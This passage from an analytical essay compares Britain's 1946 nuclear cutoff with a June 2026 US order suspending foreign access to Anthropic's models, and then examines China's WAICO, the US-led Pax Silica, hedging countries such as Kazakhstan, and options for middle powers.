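The jump from 16 to 59 per cent exaggerates the change, because the earlier figure averages the United States with a Soviet Union that fought very little by this measure. The Cold War figure covers only three wars, almost certainly Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. If so, the United States alone was at war for about 13 of those 44 years, or 30 per cent, and its rate roughly doubled.

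Monteiro thought the increase came partly from having only one great power. During the Cold War, a small state threatened by one superpower could ask the other for protection. Without that option, a state that refuses to give in to the United States has to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the United States may attack to stop it from doing so. This is one argument for a plural order, since a second strong power could again offer protection.

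Wohlforth (2012) strongly disagreed with the claim that American dominance had made the world less peaceful. He wrote that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system emerged in the seventeenth century, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of people killed or the chance that any given state was at war. He called Monteiro's measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" Fighting insurgents in those two countries accounted for well over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990, but Monteiro's theory was about wars between states.

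Both can be right, because major powers did not fight each other and wars between states were rare, but the United States, which faced no serious rival, fought unusually often. Wohlforth's evidence does not show that American dominance caused the peace, since nuclear weapons and trade may also have contributed. His description fits the years before 2012 better than the years since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

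The United States also used its power through sanctions. In his essay for The Ideas Letter, Walt complained that Washington had imposed more than 15,000 of them, affecting 60 per cent of low-income countries, and that they rarely changed the behaviour of the governments concerned. He put the cost of American wars and interventions since 2001 at more than $5 trillion. He blamed the overconfidence that comes with unchecked power, because American officials could keep repeating policies whose worst effects fell on foreigners. Walt has long argued for a more restrained foreign policy, and his list leaves out much that went well, but it suggests that a dominant state can do great harm without meaning to.

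None of the governments the United States attacked in those four wars was an American ally, and none had nuclear weapons or a great power willing to defend it. Middle powers such as Germany and Japan could disapprove of the invasion of Iraq without fearing that they might be attacked next, which is probably one reason they never tried to build a coalition against the United States.

### Allies begin to feel threatened

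That confidence had weakened by 2026. In January 2025, President-elect Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. He also talked about using economic pressure to make Canada part of the United States. In December 2025, Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. A month later, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then backed down within days.

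Of the factors that Walt says make a state threatening, American intentions had changed more than American power or weapons. Distance no longer reassured everyone either, since Canada borders the United States. The institutions that Ikenberry relied on also looked weaker, because the threats came from inside the alliance meant to prevent them. By both explanations, a coalition should have become more likely, regardless of the speed of AI progress.

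It is unclear so far whether American allies are balancing against the United States. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their spending on defence and related needs to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. But Trump had demanded the increase, and most European governments justified it by pointing to Russia, so it is weak evidence of balancing. Many of these governments still depend on American forces to deter Russia, and Japan depends on them to deter China.

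Layne argued that allies can balance against a hegemon even if they do not expect it to attack them. He described a new form of balancing, "leash-slipping", in which such states build up their armed forces so they can run an independent foreign policy. A European government might pay for its own AI models for much the same reason, especially after Washington briefly withdrew the American ones in June 2026.

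## When the United States cut off its allies, 1946 and 2026

The withdrawal of American AI models in June 2026 had a precedent. In August 1946, Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs. Britain built its own bomb and got American help back almost twelve years later, while America's allies in 2026 got the models back after 18 days. Both cutoffs suddenly gave a dependent ally a reason to arm itself, join with others or turn to America's rival.

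### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain started serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but the American project soon overtook it. In August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the two efforts. Under the agreement, neither country would use the bomb against others, or tell them about it, without the other's consent. About two dozen scientists from the British mission went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In September 1944, the two leaders initialled a promise to continue full collaboration after the war.

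Hardly anyone in Congress knew about these promises. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials couldn't find their copy of the 1944 paper because somebody had filed it with naval documents. On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It prohibited sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country, including Britain. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

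That October, British ministers discussed whether to build a plant to enrich uranium. The two ministers responsible for the economy thought the country could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and disagreed. According to an official who was there, Bevin didn't want any future foreign secretary to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. "We've got to have this thing over here, whatever it costs," he said. In January 1947, six ministers secretly approved the bomb itself, and Parliament learned of it 16 months later.

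William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, so Britain already knew roughly what it was trying to build, but it still had to build reactors and make plutonium. On 3 October 1952, it exploded its first bomb in the hull of a frigate off Western Australia, five years and nine months after the decision. Four weeks later, the United States tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful. Britain needed another five years to match that.

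Britain also tried to bargain. A wartime arrangement gave it half of the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, which the Americans badly wanted. In January 1948, Britain let the Americans have all of the ore for two years and gave up its veto over their use of the bomb. In return, it got information in nine areas, very little of it about weapons. Britain had traded away its best source of leverage for little, which is a discouraging precedent for countries that hope to trade chip-making equipment for access to AI. Talks about a closer partnership began in 1949 but collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, one of their own physicists, who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

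Congress loosened the restrictions in July 1958, allowing the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain met this condition, so it got help with building nuclear weapons after showing that it could build them without help. Its progress was probably not the only reason for the change. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, which made capable allies more useful to the United States.

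The renewed cooperation made Britain dependent again. Britain adopted American warhead designs and in 1962 agreed to buy American Polaris missiles. France, which got no comparable help, tested its own bomb in 1960 and kept its nuclear forces separate.

The quarrel never pushed Britain towards the Soviet Union. Britain did sell the Soviets jet engines in 1946 and 1947, but it did so for the money. The Soviets copied the engines for the fighters that American pilots later faced over Korea. American bombers moved to British airfields in 1948, and Britain helped to found NATO the next year. Bevin had talked of organising western Europe and its colonies into a third power, independent of the United States and the Soviet Union, but Europe was too weak and too frightened of the Soviet army. Walt's theory would predict this outcome, because American secrecy was insulting but the Soviet Union was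 nearer and more threatening.

### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union got the bomb before Britain did. Fuchs had started passing it secrets in 1941, and in June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Stalin made the Soviet bomb project a top priority that August. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the first one built to produce plutonium started up in June 1948. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the American bomb, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

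| Country | First atomic test | Years behind | First successful two-stage hydrogen test | Years behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | November 1955 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | November 1957 | 5.0 |

Spies had given the Soviet Union the bomb's design, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build an industry to process it. By contrast, a thief with enough chips can run a stolen AI model the same day. The four-year US nuclear monopoly is therefore a better guide to how long a lead would last in robots, factories and weapons than in AI models.

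The Americans expected their nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test but before the United States had confirmed it, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. This error shows that a country can badly misjudge its lead, even over the rival it watches most closely.

The nuclear monopoly also didn't let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948. One reason was that the Americans had few bombs, about nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. By the time they had a large arsenal, the monopoly was over. A state with superintelligence might arm itself much faster.

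### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had been widening access to its strongest AI just before the government stepped in. About 50 organisations had been using Mythos Preview since early April to find flaws in important software, and had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to the Free Press Journal.

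Anthropic then released two newer models, the first of which, Fable 5, was for the general public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It prohibited access to both models by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't separate foreigners from Americans that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

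The organisations in the 15 countries may have lost less than most accounts suggest. They had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive would not affect its models other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues wrote that the order ended all foreign access to Mythos.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration, which turned up a few minor flaws that were already public. It said other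 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

Neither reason explains why the order covered Canadians and Germans. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggested that the government may have wanted to block everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and used export controls because they were available. That is plausible, because when officials first relaxed the order, they let vetted organisations use the more dangerous Mythos 5 but left Fable 5 offline. This looks more like fear of unvetted users than a plan to weaken allies.

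The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The department had never imposed a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds, or treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access.

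Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the review process in the 2018 act. A month later, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada also sued.

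On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, starting with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called the limit temporary. According to the Carnegie article, though, the administration appeared to have forced it on the company.

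Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and the government later lifted the limit on OpenAI too. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. It was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Foreign governments therefore could not tell what would trigger another order or what would end it.

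### What governments did about it

The allies mostly complained and asked for access. The European Commission warned on 14 June that measures against the risks of AI should not discriminate against partners. The next day, Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to reduce its dependence on foreign technology quickly, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the ban showed the danger of relying too much on certain models, The Edge Singapore reported. A German member of the European Parliament complained that the US government saw Europe "as an enemy".

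The leaders of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, happened to meet in Evian, France, three days after the order. Allied representatives raised the ban with Lutnick on the first evening. They discussed a plan to give "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Each ally was asking the United States to exempt it from the ban.

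French President Emmanuel Macron went furthest. He called the order "strictly nationalist", though he was glad the Americans recognised the danger of frontier models. He pleaded with Trump for access and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched foreign customers on and off. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down, Newsday (2026) reported.

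The summit produced no joint response to the order. Its statements did not mention countries' wish to control the AI they use, according to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). The other six members could have issued a declaration without the United States, but France preferred not to annoy Trump. All six had the same recent grievance and were already meeting in person, so acting together was about as easy as it could be.

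Some other ideas got no further than proposals in June:

- Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*.
- In India, people called for a national AI fund of $5 billion a year and for greater use of open-source models, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.
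- The Chatham House article on the summit called for a permanent alliance of market economies without the United States or China, built on trade ties between the European Union and a Pacific trade bloc.

The Commission also announced a package to promote European AI and other technology that month, but the announcement came before the order, so it isn't evidence of a response to it.

No American ally is known to have approached a Chinese supplier during the ban. The Indian calls for open-source models come closest, because many of the best ones are Chinese. But downloading a Chinese model does not align a country with China, and American companies use such models too.

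By late October, little seems to have changed. The Carnegie article found governments "scrambling to respond", some wanting national models and others wanting to pool resources, but many had "yet to make serious moves of any kind". In *The Awareness Gap*, written before the order, Leicht warned that Washington might one day restrict access to models, though he wrongly thought the Trump administration was not much inclined to. He also doubted that any event would shock middle powers into changing course, and so far he looks right.

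Five months after the McMahon Act, six British ministers decided to build a bomb, and the government did not announce it for more than a year. Similarly, a ministry of defence that began a secret AI programme in the summer of 2026 would look inactive today. But a programme of any size would be hard to hide, because it would need a great many chips, and nearly all of the best ones come from American companies.

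### Twelve years and eighteen days

| | Britain from 1946 | American allies in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the cut-off | 11 years and 11 months | 18 days |
| Substitutes available at once | None | Other American models, Chinese open-weight models and weaker European ones |
| Time to build a substitute | 5 years and 9 months from decision to test | European developers were 6 to 12 months behind in late 2025 |
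| How it ended | Congress changed the law after Britain had built atomic and hydrogen bombs | The Commerce Department withdrew its order after talks with Anthropic |
| Movement towards the rival | None | No sign of any |

The allies probably responded differently mainly because Britain was cut off for about 12 years, while the 2026 cut-off lasted 18 days. No government could have built a replacement for Fable 5 in that time, and once it was back, spending billions on one became much harder to justify.

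Money also explains why the 2026 ban was short. The McMahon Act cost American companies nothing, because none of them sold atomic bombs. The ban on Fable 5 took a product away from customers worldwide, and Brookings pointed out that it wrecked the administration's own plan to get other countries to adopt American AI. As long as American companies earn a lot abroad, they will lose revenue every day a ban lasts, which gives Washington a reason to end it. This gives allies some protection, but it is weakest for models with military uses, where they need it most. The government could keep such a model from foreigners for years without costing American companies many sales.

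Substitutes were also much easier to find in 2026. Customers who lost Fable 5 could switch that evening to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. A government that waited could therefore hope to buy or download much of what it had lost, while Britain in 1946 had no other supplier.

This makes a cut-off less harmful but also weakens the motive to build. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that losing American AI would reduce a country's output by 5.5 per cent. An 18-day ban on all of it would cost about 0.27 per cent of a year's output. If that happened every five years, a country with an annual output of $5 trillion would lose an average of $2.7 billion a year, which would not justify a serious attempt to match the American laboratories. A twelve-year ban would cost 66 per cent of a year's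 output. With just a 1 per cent chance of one starting each year, the same country's expected loss would be $33 billion a year. The June ban was a good reason to invest only if it made governments think a long one was more likely.

### Time to build a substitute

Britain got its first atomic bomb a little over seven years after the United States. That was soon enough, because technology was advancing at the ordinary twentieth-century pace and an older atomic bomb could still destroy a city, whatever weapons the Americans had by then.

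If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century, a country would have to stay within about nine months of the United States to be no further behind than Britain was. In nine months, a government starting from nothing could barely get permission for a large data centre. At twice the twentieth-century pace, it would have about three and a half years, which is realistically enough time to build a data centre, hire researchers and train a decent model. A slow transition would therefore let a country respond as Britain did, at least if it were rich and started promptly.

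How much the extra time helps depends on what the AI is for. A three-year-old model can serve a hospital or tax office well. In hacking, an old model may be close to useless against a new one, because the defender's model has to find flaws before the attacker's does. Being behind mattered unusually little with nuclear weapons, because a country needed only enough of them to make attacking it too damaging. Mediocre AI doesn't guarantee a middle power that kind of protection.

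A slow transition would also give governments time to learn from short cut-offs before they faced a long one. In a fast transition, the June 2026 cut-off might be their only warning. More time would also help them recruit the people they need. Britain could start work on its own bomb quickly in 1947 because its scientists had come home from Los Alamos. Many foreigners work in American AI laboratories today, and the order of 12 June locked Anthropic's foreign employees out of the company's best models for two weeks. If Washington kept them out for a year, some of them would probably go home too.

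## The Chinese-led and American-led AI groupings

In June 2026, while American allies were asking Washington to restore their access to AI, China was preparing to launch its own AI organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. No NATO member signed, nor did Japan, South Korea or Australia. The United States had started its own grouping, Pax Silica, seven months earlier, and nine or ten countries joined it while the June ban was still in force.

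### Who signed in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual AI conference, where he also warned of an AI monopoly, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the APEC summit, which Donald Trump skipped, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* (2025).

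*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentioned China's signature separately from those of the "29 countries", which left it unclear whether China was one of them. The full list of signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, comes to 29 only if China is included. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July.

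| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
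| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

That makes 37 countries. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gave the number as 38 in November, so either another country had joined or China had been counted twice.

### What the members promised

The agreement places few obligations on its members. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, reviewed it article by article. The agreement restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include matching suppliers of AI with buyers, training people, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software. Members pay an annual contribution based on the scale of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and can leave with a year's notice. Magliveras describes no obligation to share models or computing power, buy Chinese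 products or take China's side in a dispute.

China also has no formal veto. The members decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With 37 members, a quorum would be 25, and if all 25 voted, 17 could carry a decision. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and supplying most of the technology. The organisation can also accept money from companies if its council approves, so Chinese AI developers could help fund a body that finds them customers.

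The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Xi made some more concrete promises in his conference speech, which BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) printed in full. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groups and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. If all these places went to WAICO's other 36 members, each could send about 28 people a year.

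In his own speech, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, called for wider access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reported. Xi offered no computing power. Cambodia can download China's open-weight models, but so can every country that did not join the Chinese-led grouping.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to build supply chains for AI that depend less on China. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. According to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, the first seven signatories in December 2025 were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as founders, and lists Taiwan, Canada and the European Union as guests. India joined in February 2026, and by August the initiative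 had 25 signatories.

They signed a declaration of intent, which is even less binding than WAICO's treaty. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called the arrangement "very flexible" in IANS's *AI security* (2026). A separate AI statement with 35 signatories commits governments to favour growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

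The direct benefits have been modest too. Helberg's examples were $50 million for a logistics system in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum written with Stanford University, and an economic zone in the Philippines. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in December that the United States and nine partners had signed another declaration in San Francisco and proposed a $250 million fund, though it was unclear who would pay for it. The bigger attractions are probably private investment and a better chance of getting American chips.

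Membership in Pax Silica did not exempt a country's citizens from the June ban, which covered British, Japanese and South Korean citizens although their governments had been members from the start. Yet on 25 June, with the ban in its second week, the State Department announced nine new members at a summit in Washington, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). MLex counted ten. The new members had presumably been negotiating for some time, so their decision to join is weak evidence of what they thought of the ban, but none of them seems to have considered it a reason to stay away.

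### What each side brings

WAICO's 37 members produce roughly a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates, and China produces about two-thirds of that. The other 36 together produce about 8 per cent of world output. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan, none of which joined, together produce 31 per cent.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica |
| --- | --- | --- |
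| Members | 37 in July 2026 | 25 in August 2026 |
| Share of world output | About 25% | About 36% for the first seven signatories alone |
| Legal form | Treaty, awaiting ratifications in November 2026 | Declaration of intent |
| Main obligation | Annual contribution | Coordination on supply chains |
| Main benefits | Training, common standards, contacts with Chinese suppliers | Investment projects, contacts with American suppliers |
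| Strongest position in the supply chain | Refined minerals | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

The gap is wider in computing. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and China has most of the rest. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities. Malaysia has large data centres, but they run largely on American chips, and the US rule of November 2026 restricts how much of their capacity Chinese companies can rent.

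The countries that stayed out also control most of the hard steps in making an AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Japan supplies much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals, South Korea makes most of the fast memory, and Taiwan makes nearly all of the best processors. Canada and the United Kingdom matter less in manufacturing, though the British company Arm designs parts of many processors. Among WAICO's members, Malaysia and Vietnam package and test chips, and China makes less advanced chips in large numbers.

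China's strongest source of leverage is its refining of about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. In October 2025, it announced much tighter controls on exporting them. Within weeks, China and the United States agreed a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended one of its export rules. China had successfully deterred the United States, but it did so alone, nine months before WAICO existed.

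Pax Silica draws the countries that control the other bottlenecks into cooperation with Washington. It is designed to coordinate supplies of chip-making equipment and memory with the United States, so the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to leave it, or at least ignore it, before using those supplies to resist American pressure. Elcano adds that Europe has weakened its own bargaining power by lacking a coherent semiconductor policy.

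### Kazakhstan joins both

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica and WAICO within three weeks. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes the country as a rare example of one trying to bridge the two groups. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, said that "everyone is hedging."

Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, cheap electricity and many of the minerals that AI hardware requires. Earlier in 2026, its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in the country in 2025, according to local officials. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke at the Shanghai conference and offered to host WAICO's office for Central Asia.

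The State Department told the Associated Press that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while seriously engaging in initiatives with a competing vision of AI. But Kazakhstan was still in both the American-led and Chinese-led groupings in late October.

Kazakhstan has good reasons to stay in both groupings until somebody forces it to choose. Suppose its American ties are worth 5 a year and its Chinese ties 4, so that keeping both is worth 9. If the United States expelled Kazakhstan and cut its ties, Kazakhstan would still have the 4 from China, whereas siding with the United States from the start would give it 5. Hedging is therefore better unless the chance of expulsion is above 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them much, because a country that hedges risks only one of its two relationships. Kazakhstan could also wait for an ultimatum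 and then give WAICO notice that it is leaving. The United States would probably have to expel a country to stop others from hedging.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls such places "swing countries". He thinks they have some power because Beijing must court third countries to build a coalition, while Washington already has its allies. They help somewhat to deter American coercion, since a country that can turn to China is harder to threaten. But a swing country benefits from staying available to both sides, so it has little reason to help either one check the other. If AI progresses slowly, these countries could hedge comfortably for years, which would delay a Chinese-led coalition.

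India hedges less formally. It sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not join WAICO, and is the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies to stay out. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, attributes this to poor relations with China and worry about Chinese influence over critical technology. Indian companies nonetheless use Chinese models. Industry executives say these can cut the cost of running AI by about 90%, and some start-ups develop a product on an American model before switching to a Chinese one to save money.

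India would like to depend on neither country, but its spending on AI does not suggest that it expects to achieve this soon. In the financial year ending in March 2026, the government allocated 20 billion rupees to AI but spent only 3.79 billion, or 19 per cent.

### Counterweight, forum or market

Beijing presents WAICO as a remedy for unequal access to AI. In his speech, Xi called for "a symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo by one country, and warned of a "new historical injustice" if poor countries fell behind. He also opposed applying national security too broadly to AI. He did not name the United States, but the reference was clear five weeks after the June ban. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that AI "should not be owned by major countries", although China is one of the two countries that come closest to owning it.

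This is partly fair, because most members can't realistically build their own frontier models, and China publishes good ones that they can run cheaply. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and praised China's open-source work.

Critics mostly object to the rules that might come with the technology. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argued that Beijing wants international standards that put state control ahead of individual liberties, and would use WAICO to agree on positions before taking them to the United Nations. Two months before the signing, he thought developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but more than 30 have since done so, at least formally. He may still be right that they will take what they want from China's offer and ignore its ideology, since the agreement allows this.

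WAICO adds less to China's voting strength than its critics might fear. China and Zambia already chair a UN group on AI training that has about 80 members (countries and UN bodies), more than twice as many as WAICO. The United States has also remained active in this diplomacy. In September, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed on a statement favouring policies that promote innovation. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presented this as the start of an American response to WAICO.

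In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, described WAICO as bringing together projects that China was already running with individual countries. She thinks it is a mistake to see it mainly as a rule-making body. WAICO could give China more partners and open channels for its AI, and Chinese standards might then spread through the products themselves. She also said the brief American ban could make China look like the steadier supplier.

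On the evidence so far, WAICO is mainly a market for Chinese technology, and secondarily a forum. Chinese models do not depend much on it to find users. In the last week of June, before anyone had signed, developers using the online marketplace OpenRouter sent Chinese models 78 per cent more traffic than American ones, according to India's World. This shows that cheap models can spread without a treaty, but it overstates China's overall position because OpenRouter leaves out most of the people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

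Those models give WAICO's members some protection from another American ban, because companies that already ran Chinese systems would barely notice it. But relying on Chinese technology could expose a country to Chinese pressure instead. Basu points out that Huawei already holds critical positions in the AI systems of several countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America, which gives Beijing leverage over them.

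Commercial pressure could also reduce the supply of free models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argued in the CEIAS article that Chinese companies will struggle to make money from models that anyone can download. If they run short of cash, they may have to charge more, publish less or rely on the state. Any of these would make their products a less dependable substitute for American AI.

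WAICO is far from being a counterweight. Its members have not committed to help one another if the United States pressures one of them, and members other than China have little they could withhold in response.

### Why rich democracies stay out

The European Union and the other six absentees have shown no interest in joining WAICO. If they did join, their 31 per cent of world output would raise the group's share from 25 to 56 per cent, past the halfway mark that mattered in Davidson's model. They would also bring ASML's chipmaking machines, Japanese materials and South Korean memory chips.

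Security is the main obstacle to a coalition between middle powers and China. South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for protection, and China is Taiwan's main military threat. For most European governments, the nearest danger is Russia. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, and Chinese exports have helped sustain its war in Ukraine. A grouping that includes both Russia and China can't easily reassure countries that arm themselves against either.

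Trade disputes also divide the European Union and China. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that both the EU and the United States restrict Chinese technology on security grounds. The EU has charged extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars since 2024, and China's controls on rare earths disrupted European car factories in 2025.

Governments can settle such disputes fairly quickly when they want to. In January 2026, after a year of American tariffs and talk of annexation, Canada agreed to let in some Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in return for relief for its farmers. Trump then threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a full trade deal with China. American pressure can therefore push an ally towards China, but closer ties might bring heavy tariffs. Canada still did not join WAICO six months later.

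Another concern is exchanging one dominant power for another. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that China was using parallel institutions to make its model of state-controlled information seem normal, and called Serbia's membership a wake-up call for Europe. Chinese models may refuse to discuss subjects that Beijing censors, wherever people run them. The European Union also has its own AI law, as Magliveras points out, so it has less need for rules made by others.

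A slow transition would leave time to settle trade disputes, and perhaps for Europe to become less dependent on American forces, but it would probably not ease the fear of China. Rich democracies might therefore buy more from China without trusting it any more.

Some governments have tried a grouping that neither superpower leads. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing of AI "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call covers accidents and misuse, so it would not keep American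 models available in France or Canada if the US government ordered another ban.

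## Two plans for middle powers

Two plans are more ambitious and would better protect middle powers from another American ban. In the first, middle powers would pool their money, chips and researchers to build their own frontier model. In the second, they would keep using American AI and bargain for a guarantee that the supply will continue.

### Building a model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for pooling. The group of 29, which includes the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argued that countries without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, worsen the terms or cut them off, but if they hold back, they fall behind in industry, science and war.

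AI suits joint projects because most of the cost of a model comes before anyone uses it. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. If ten countries split a $5 billion training run equally, each would pay $500 million and get the whole model.

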